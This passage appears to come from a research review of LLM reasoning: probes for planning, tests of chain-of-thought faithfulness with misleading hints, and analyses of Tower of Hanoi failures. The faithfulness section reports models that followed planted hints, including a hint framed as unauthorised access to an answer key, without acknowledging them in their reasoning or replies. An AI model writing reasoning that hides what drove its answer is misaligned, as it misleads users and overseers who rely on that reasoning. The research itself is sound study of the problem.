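Jacopin (2026) reports the clearest negative result in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The newline intervention had no effect on the rhyme in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Interventions worked only at the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word was due. When Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let a model write the whole line, the line nearly always began with that word (in 703 of 720 samples) and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

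Jacopin had to identify features by a different method from Anthropic's, so these tests might have missed the features that hold a plan. A further test avoids this problem. Jacopin replaced the entire hidden state at the newline, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the replacement. These small models evidently don't store a rhyme at the newline in a form that affects the line. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, and not as a refutation of it, because Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger. (Anthropic hasn't published its size.)

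### When the answer to a long calculation appears

A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, compared with fewer than ten in a line of verse. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hidden states early in such a chain already contain its outcome.

Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small adapter that they trained separately for each layer. It compresses a hidden state to 256 numbers, expands it again, and passes the result to the model's own output step. To predict the final answer, it computes

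$$\widetilde{H} = \mathrm{GeLU}(HA)\,B, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(\widetilde{H}L)$$

where $H$ is the hidden state, $A$ and $B$ are the matrices that training adjusts, GeLU is a standard non-linear function, and $L$ is the model's output matrix, which stays fixed. $P$ gives a probability for each token that could be the answer. The training examples pair states from all along a chain with the answer at its end, so the probe learns to predict that answer as early as the states allow.

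Xu and colleagues used 12 tasks in three groups:

- explicit calculations: parity, a task about loops called Cycle, and finding the largest sum of a subsequence;
- mathematics and logic problems: GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR and Zebra;
- questions about knowledge or a text: CommonsenseQA, MMLU, QuALITY and GPQA.

The researchers turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions so that every task had a fixed set of answers. One model was Qwen3-32B as released, and the other was Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The training gave reasoning chains of a little over 1,000 characters instead of more than 10,000. They treated the trained model as an upper bound on how much planning the tasks would reveal.

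Their version of parity asks whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The chain goes through the sequence digit by digit. Just after the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Just after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.94 for the larger one. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so the network had the information it needed to finish the count before the chain reached the last digit, but the probe didn't detect the result until then.

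In the Cycle task, a list of links forms either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model has to say whether two points lie on the same loop. The probe could recover the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or closed a loop in its chain of thought.

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose within the first few tokens. But this early signal was weak. On almost all the tasks, the probe's guess from the start of the chain was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply without a chain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects a rough match with familiar patterns rather than a solution the network has already worked out.

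The signal still has a practical use. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens of reasoning, Xu and colleagues stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. With Qwen3-32B, this skipped the chain on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no parity problems. Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, but it could hardly have fallen far, because the method skipped just 2.8% of chains across all 12 tasks. With the specially trained model, it skipped 13.3% of chains and accuracy fell by 0.47 points.

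They also looked for plans that don't include the answer. From a hidden state in the specially trained model, the probe's five best guesses included the token two places ahead more than half of the time, and accuracy declined over the following tokens. It declined less on parity and Cycle, where the chains follow a fixed pattern. The total length of the reasoning was hard to predict at the outset, except on parity and the subsequence task, where a longer input means a longer chain.

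### A value can be readable without being used

Most of Xu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, as does part of an earlier argument about written reasoning. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". B is a sub-answer, a result the model needs to find A. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its chain of thought, their probe recovered the sub-answer 50.5% of the time and the answer 17.9% of the time. While the model was writing the chain, both figures rose to nearly 100%. Activation patching showed that the final answer depended mainly on the model's internal states within the chain and very little on those in the problem statement. They concluded that models compute sub-answers as they write.

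The 50.5% might mean that the network had partly worked out B in advance, or that something else in the hidden state happens to help a probe guess B. Merin, an independent researcher, re-tested this claim in a preprint, which shows how easily probe results can overstate or understate what a network has worked out.

A probe can miss a value that is present in a model's hidden states. Merin made ten versions of a word problem that were identical except for a single digit, so any difference between the hidden states at the end of the prompts must come from that digit. A probe that could compare the versions recovered the digit, on average, at least about 80% of the time in each of four models. An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even with 45,000 training questions, the best result was 52%.

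This weakens the parity result only slightly. Ordinary probes did badly on varied word problems, but they recovered numbers almost perfectly from prompts that differed only in their numbers, and parity problems more closely resemble those prompts. Xu and colleagues also found that models scored close to chance on parity and Cycle questions when they answered without a chain, a result that doesn't depend on a probe.

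A probe can also succeed when the network has not computed the answer. If a hidden state contains copies of the 2 and the 3 from "B = 2 + 3", a probe trained to predict B can do some of the adding itself. Merin found that even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace at the end of the prompt.

Finally, the network may work out a value but not use it at the position where the probe finds it. In Merin's test with cities and capitals, a simple readout at the last token of the prompt identified the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the entire hidden state at that token did not change the answer at any layer tested up to the 20th. The country affected the answer only through the hidden state at the city's name, several tokens earlier.

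A probe can recover a value that the model doesn't use, because a hidden state holds a lot of information at once and each later part of the network responds to only some of it. Training a probe means searching for any pattern in the numbers that predicts the value, whether or not anything later in the network responds to that pattern. Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, but no one would say that the model was planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore uses separate terms for a position where a probe can recover the coming rhyme and a position where replacing the hidden state changes the rhyme.

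Merin then applied interventions to Kudo and colleagues' problems in Qwen2.5-7B. The model got 69% of them right when it had to answer without a chain, so it was combining three numbers without writing anything in between. To test whether it worked out B at B's equation and passed the result along to the answer, Merin replaced the hidden states at all five positions between that equation and the token before the answer, at every layer, with states from a problem with a different B. If those positions carried B, the answer should have changed to match the new value, but it did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at one of the original digits changed the answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

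The original digits affected the answer until about layer 23 of 28, so the network seems to use them directly and combine them late. Merin acknowledges that it may even have memorised the answers for combinations of three small numbers.

This partly supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. In a second version of the test, where the two problems had different answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, so the network may weakly carry the answer or something that helps determine it. When the model did write a chain, Merin's tests couldn't establish whether it held the sub-answer before the chain began. The re-test also covers only one of the nine models, with single-digit numbers.

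### Why a model might plan a rhyme but not a count

The network can choose "rabbit" before working out the rest of the line, since many lines can end in "rabbit". The Dallas question needs one intermediate fact, which the network can retrieve in some layers and use in later ones. Parity, by contrast, depends on every digit, so a count that leaves out even one is no better than a guess. There is also no familiar pattern to match, as there may be for a common-sense question. A model could therefore choose a rhyme several words ahead and still not have the parity of a string until it has written out the last step of the count.

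Xu and colleagues probed for the answer, the exact words and the number of steps. Their results are evidence against a complete and precise plan for a long calculation, but they don't rule out a general idea of how to proceed. A network might represent an approach, such as following the links from one point until the path closes, without representing any of those three details.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small or older models. Apart from Haiku, the models in these experiments had between 0.6 and 34 billion parameters. Kudo and colleagues used activation patching on models across most of that range, but Hanna and Ameisen, like Jacopin, intervened on planned words only in models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Planning increased with size among the Qwen-3 models, so the leading models of 2026 may plan further ahead than any of these.

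## Misleading hints: whether the written reasoning produces the answer

On common-sense questions, Xu and colleagues used a probe to detect a weak trace of the answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. A model might therefore settle on an answer early and then write an argument to fit it. If all written reasoning worked like that, the written steps would be no evidence that the model had solved the problem in steps.

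Researchers call reasoning faithful when it accurately describes the process that led to the answer. Nobody can observe that whole process directly, so researchers change the question or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### The same question with a hint added

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2023. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint.

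Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a version of the Anthropic experiment on 12 newer or comparable models, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed it was correct, and another told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation. A third put the option in a fake answer key in the question's metadata. The other two written hints presented it as the answer the automatic grader expected, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. (The sixth hint only reordered the options and rarely changed the answer, so Young left it out of the main analysis.)

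The five written hints moved the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in each of these runs openly relied on the hint. As a second measure, Young searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and gave the cases without a match to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Runs in which the answer moved | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
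|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the runs. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

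These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet judged whether the argument relied on the professor's opinion. The gap of more than 40 points suggests that models often mentioned the professor and then gave an argument that didn't seem to depend on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of its runs, far more often than in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for judging.

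Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so it isn't clear how often a model would have switched to the same wrong option anyway. This matters most for the earlier-answer hint, which changed the answer in only about 11% of runs. If some of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, there was no influence to include in the written reasoning for those runs.

A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short reply will leave out much of the reasoning anyway.

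Models can also give misleading reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary questions, such as a model answering "yes" to two questions when the answers can't both be true, and giving a different argument for each. Reasoning models did better but still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

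The hint experiment checks whether the reasoning mentions one particular cause, but not whether the written steps affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for that effect in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the reasoning. They used an Anthropic assistant model with 175 billion parameters, whose chains of thought averaged four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer as it did with the full reasoning, the missing sentences probably hadn't determined it.

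In another test, the researchers replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67%, which was also wrong. It used the altered figure in its reasoning even though the question still contained the correct one.

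The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Test | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68% → 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% → 66% | 12% | 23% |
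| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% → 63% | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% → 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88% → 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning far more in algebra than in school science. On ARC-Easy, it answered nearly all the questions correctly without written reasoning, so the reasoning could have contributed little. But reasoning can determine an answer without making it more accurate. On LogiQA, cutting or altering the reasoning often changed the answer, yet writing it out raised accuracy by only one point.

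Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model needed the content of its reasoning or only the extra computation. They replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and accuracy didn't improve. This extends Wei and colleagues' experiment with dots to more tasks. When another model reworded the chain without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit probably didn't come from the exact wording either.

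The results with dots may not apply to every model, however. Pan and colleagues cite later studies in which models benefited from dots or from a special "pause" token. A network can evidently learn to use extra forward passes without writing readable steps, though Lanham and colleagues' model did not.

Dependence on written steps also varied with model size and problem difficulty. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. When models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, larger models again depended less on written steps, and so did models given easier sums. Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning. But larger models may simply be able to solve more of these problems without writing anything, in which case the written steps would still matter on harder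 ones.

If a model's answer stays the same despite a mistake in its written reasoning, the reasoning may still have contributed to the answer. According to Pan and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues found that a model worked on a problem directly from the question while also following its written steps, and that the two routes converged in later layers. Either route might have been enough to produce the answer. Models also sometimes correct an error internally but leave the incorrect line in the text. Cabannes and colleagues found attention components that retrieve the result of the previous written step for use in the next, which is direct evidence that a network can use what it has written.

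Today's reasoning models write much longer chains than the model in the 2023 study. In Young's experiment, the median length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across models. These models often check their work, so they might detect and correct a planted mistake. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with four alternatives: the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning supplied by researchers, a slightly corrupted version, and irrelevant text of the same length. This would help separate the effects of content and length, but Boman reports no results yet.

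### Reasoning that leaves something out

Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for option B, and the model finds one and follows it to its conclusion. If the written reasoning never mentions the professor, it is incomplete, but the argument may still have produced the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that hints often work this way, by influencing choices within the reasoning.

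In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested whether a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. They first tested three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, their judge found no mention of the hint in the reasoning. But when they replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their tests, and in 60% in one.

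They then separated the effects of the hint and the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model wrote for each. If $p_h$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

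To measure the direct effect, the researchers added the hint to the question but kept the original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question and supplied the reasoning the model had written with the hint present. Both effects are averages over many questions.

The indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The hinted answer became more likely even though neither the question nor the reasoning mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger with a subtler hint, in which black squares marked the suggested option. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, was an exception because the reasoning it wrote after seeing the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

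A positive indirect effect shows that the text influences the answer, but not that the model worked out the answer by writing the text. The measured effect would also be positive if the model settled on B before writing, wrote a one-sided argument that ended by choosing B, and then followed that text when it replied.

The judge was also unreliable, since it caught only 31% of the hint mentions that the researchers found by hand. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusion held.

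*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) takes the opposing position that researchers shouldn't treat written reasoning as an explanation, because models may use shortcuts that don't appear in it. It found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated it as one. The warning is reasonable for someone who needs to know why a model recommended a treatment. Someone asking whether a model solved an algebra problem in steps only needs evidence that the steps determined the answer, even if the text leaves out other influences.

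### Hints that take work to use

A model given the hint "the professor believes the answer is B" can copy the letter without any working. We may therefore learn little from hints like this about problems that a model can't solve without writing steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, addressed this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

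METR used mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then supplied clues to the answers, drawn from a set of 131. One clue was a software update note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

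Before the main test, METR measured how often each model could work out each clue without written reasoning. All three models gave the right answer at least 99% of the time on versions of the professor, metadata and grader hints. METR classed a clue as requiring reasoning if a model got it right no more than 1% of the time without writing any steps.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned using a clue, and those three may have been labelling errors. However, the models did not reliably acknowledge the clue, even when it was difficult. METR illustrates this with an invented example in which a model falsely claims to have seen a multiplication in a dream, but then works it out correctly and uses that calculation to reach the answer.

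Dhoot found a similar divide across 11 models from six families, in a replication of work by Emmons and colleagues. The rate at which models followed hints without disclosing them was well above the baseline for simple hints, but close to it for hints that required computation.

METR's result comes from somewhat artificial conditions. The models often ignored the clues and tried to solve the original problems, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues, which may also have made them more open about doing so. METR also relied on OpenAI's o3 to judge the reasoning and checked by hand only the difficult-clue runs that o3 had flagged as unfaithful, so any unfaithful run that o3 judged faithful would be missing from the count.

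## The Tower of Hanoi: why long solutions fail

When an answer depends on written steps, one wrong step can spoil it, and longer solutions have more steps that could be wrong. The Tower of Hanoi lets researchers lengthen a problem without changing its rules. It has three pegs and $n$ discs of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

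Before the largest disc can move, the other $n-1$ discs have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the minimum number of moves, then

$$M(1) = 1, \qquad M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

The shortest solution takes 7 moves for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten, but each move stays easy. Every other move shifts the smallest disc, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between there is only one legal way to move another disc. A person could learn this method in a few minutes and still lose their place during the 1,023 moves.

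### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to question how well reasoning models reason. They chose puzzles because models may have seen the standard mathematics tests in training, and because a puzzle's size is easy to vary. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces on a line swap sides, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

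The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves in order, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

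On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

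Models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they began to write less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far extra reasoning can help.

In another test, the researchers put a recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without the procedure. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, but there they supplied a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. Writing out that search can take far more steps than the solution itself, so the Tower of Hanoi is the better test of whether a model can follow instructions.

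### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, arguing that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. One objection concerned the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the list for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

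Shojaee and colleagues at Apple dropped the towers with more than 12 discs. But listing the moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit. He suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight discs and within the first hundred or so of 1,023 for ten. Stopping early can't explain a wrong move at that point. It might explain some of the drop in effort, though, because on large towers models tended to go straight to the final list of moves instead of working through each position. A model that skips the working will write less and probably make more mistakes.

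Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four discs and often looping through legal moves without making progress. Shortening the answers therefore didn't prevent failure, although a model that starts in the middle of a solution must also work out where it is in the procedure.

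Another possible cause is random token choice, since a model writing a long list of moves has many chances to pick an unlikely token. When Apple's researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the highest-scoring token, its accuracy collapsed at eight discs instead of nine, so randomness had helped slightly.

The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve.

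That reply holds for the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the small puzzles with a two-seat boat without much trouble. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that it could get 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. This takes 197 trips for 100 pairs and never separates an actor from their agent. With three seats, there is no such routine and there are few valid solutions.

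The length of the solution is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats it as one of three properties that limit how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with the number of possible moves and how local the effect of each move is. Within a single puzzle, however, a longer solution can by itself make a model much more likely to fail.

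### A small error rate over a thousand moves

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a 50-step solution, that a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently and without correcting mistakes. Its chance of getting $t$ moves right is then $p^t$. To find the length $H$ that the model completes half of the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

$$p^H = 0.5 \quad \Rightarrow \quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

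At $p = 0.99$ the answer is about 69 moves, and at $p = 0.999$ it is about 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows a solution about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
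| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically none | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle about 73% of the time with five discs but less than 1% of the time with nine, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. A graph of success rate against number of discs therefore falls steeply.

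So a graph like this can show a collapse even if reasoning doesn't break down at any particular point. But the formula doesn't fit Apple's results very well. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first error would come at about the same place in ten-disc and twelve-disc puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, so the size of the tower evidently affected its accuracy from early on.

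Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a fixed, independent error rate fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. For a task of length $c$, their formula for accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

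where $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the gamma function and its incomplete version, $r$ is a noise rate and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When $q = 2$ it reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.00001$, for instance, accuracy is almost perfect at 100 moves, 67% at 300 and 10% at 1,000.

Raju and Netrapalli tested it on eight tasks with DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first $c$ moves with ten discs, which they numbered in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. They also supplied a rule for choosing the disc, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's number when written in binary. Move 6 is 110, where the last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the curve fitted well. They conclude that the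 cause is accumulated random error, not a failure of reasoning.

A good fit is only indirect evidence for what happens inside attention, since many mechanisms could produce a curve of that shape and the formula has two adjustable numbers. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, apparently because the model used different methods for different lengths. It worked again once the researchers made the model follow one method. They also tested a prediction, which is more persuasive evidence. If the trouble is that attention strays to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. The labels did help on multiplication, enough for the smaller Gemini model to outperform the larger one with an ordinary prompt.

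### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula $p^t$ assumes that a model is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption with an addition task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model is given a word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers supply both the words and the dictionary, the model needs no planning or outside knowledge, and any errors are errors of execution.

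They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes and told them to reply with only the total. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That failure rate corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, which is lower than the near-100% accuracy the model started with.

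Accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake couldn't by itself make later turns count as errors. The decline could have come from the prompt getting longer or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

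Both causes mattered. With a faultless history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. But the models, including the largest, did worse the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because networks are trained to write the most likely continuation, which after many mistakes is another mistake.

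The Qwen3 models didn't show the effect when reasoning was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many earlier answers were wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a correct result over a likely continuation. It may also be because the prompt no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

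Writing out the steps made an even larger difference when the model received many words at once and had to return their sum. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled at most six, despite having hundreds of billions of parameters or more. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

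If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. That rate is hard to reconcile with a general inability to carry out long procedures. However, the additions can be done in any order, and in principle in parallel, so the 2,176 steps don't each depend on the last.

### The same wrong move every time

If a model's errors were random, a simple remedy would be to ask for each move several times and take the most common answer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried this in *LEAD*. They supplied the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. Each request went to a fresh copy of the model that got only the current position, with no record of earlier moves or mistakes.

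On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step. Uncorrected errors at that rate would ruin any long solution. But if the errors were independent, choosing each move by majority vote among 11 answers would produce a wrong move less than once in 10,000 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a similar scheme in 2025 and claimed in their paper's title to have solved a million-step task with zero errors. A tower of 20 discs takes about that many moves (1,048,575).

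In Checker Jumping, however, the models made most moves without difficulty but were wrong more than half of the time at a few positions. They usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board, dropping or adding a piece in a long row of identical letters. Voting doesn't help when most of the votes are wrong. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

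Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and counted votes across these predictions. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces a side. GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI in December 2025 and the newest model in any of these experiments, solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 pieces a side, which take 323 moves.

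Looking ahead helped GPT-5.2 with its hardest move in the 15-piece puzzle. The model got the move right half of the time when it was the next one to make, but every time when the prediction started two moves earlier. A model's chance of error at a given step therefore depends on what it has just written, and correct earlier steps can lower that chance as much as wrong ones can raise it.

### Listing the moves or writing a program

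Lawsen also objected to asking models to list every move. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote one with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages. An agent with a tool for running code could have printed all 32,767 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one doesn't show that a model understands the problem. They compare a model that writes such a program to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see the working.

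They are right that a program for the Tower of Hanoi may come from memory, but this weakens their own conclusion. If a model already knows the procedure, a wrong move in its list is a failure to carry the procedure out, so the list is a poor test of whether the model can find a solution. Their experiment with the supplied procedure supports this, because a model that failed for lack of a method should have improved when given one.

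A collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is still a failure for anyone who needs every move to be right. It shows how many steps a particular model can be trusted to carry out in a particular setup, and the experiments with voting and looking ahead show that changing the setup can change that number greatly. The collapse is much weaker evidence about whether the model can work out what to do.

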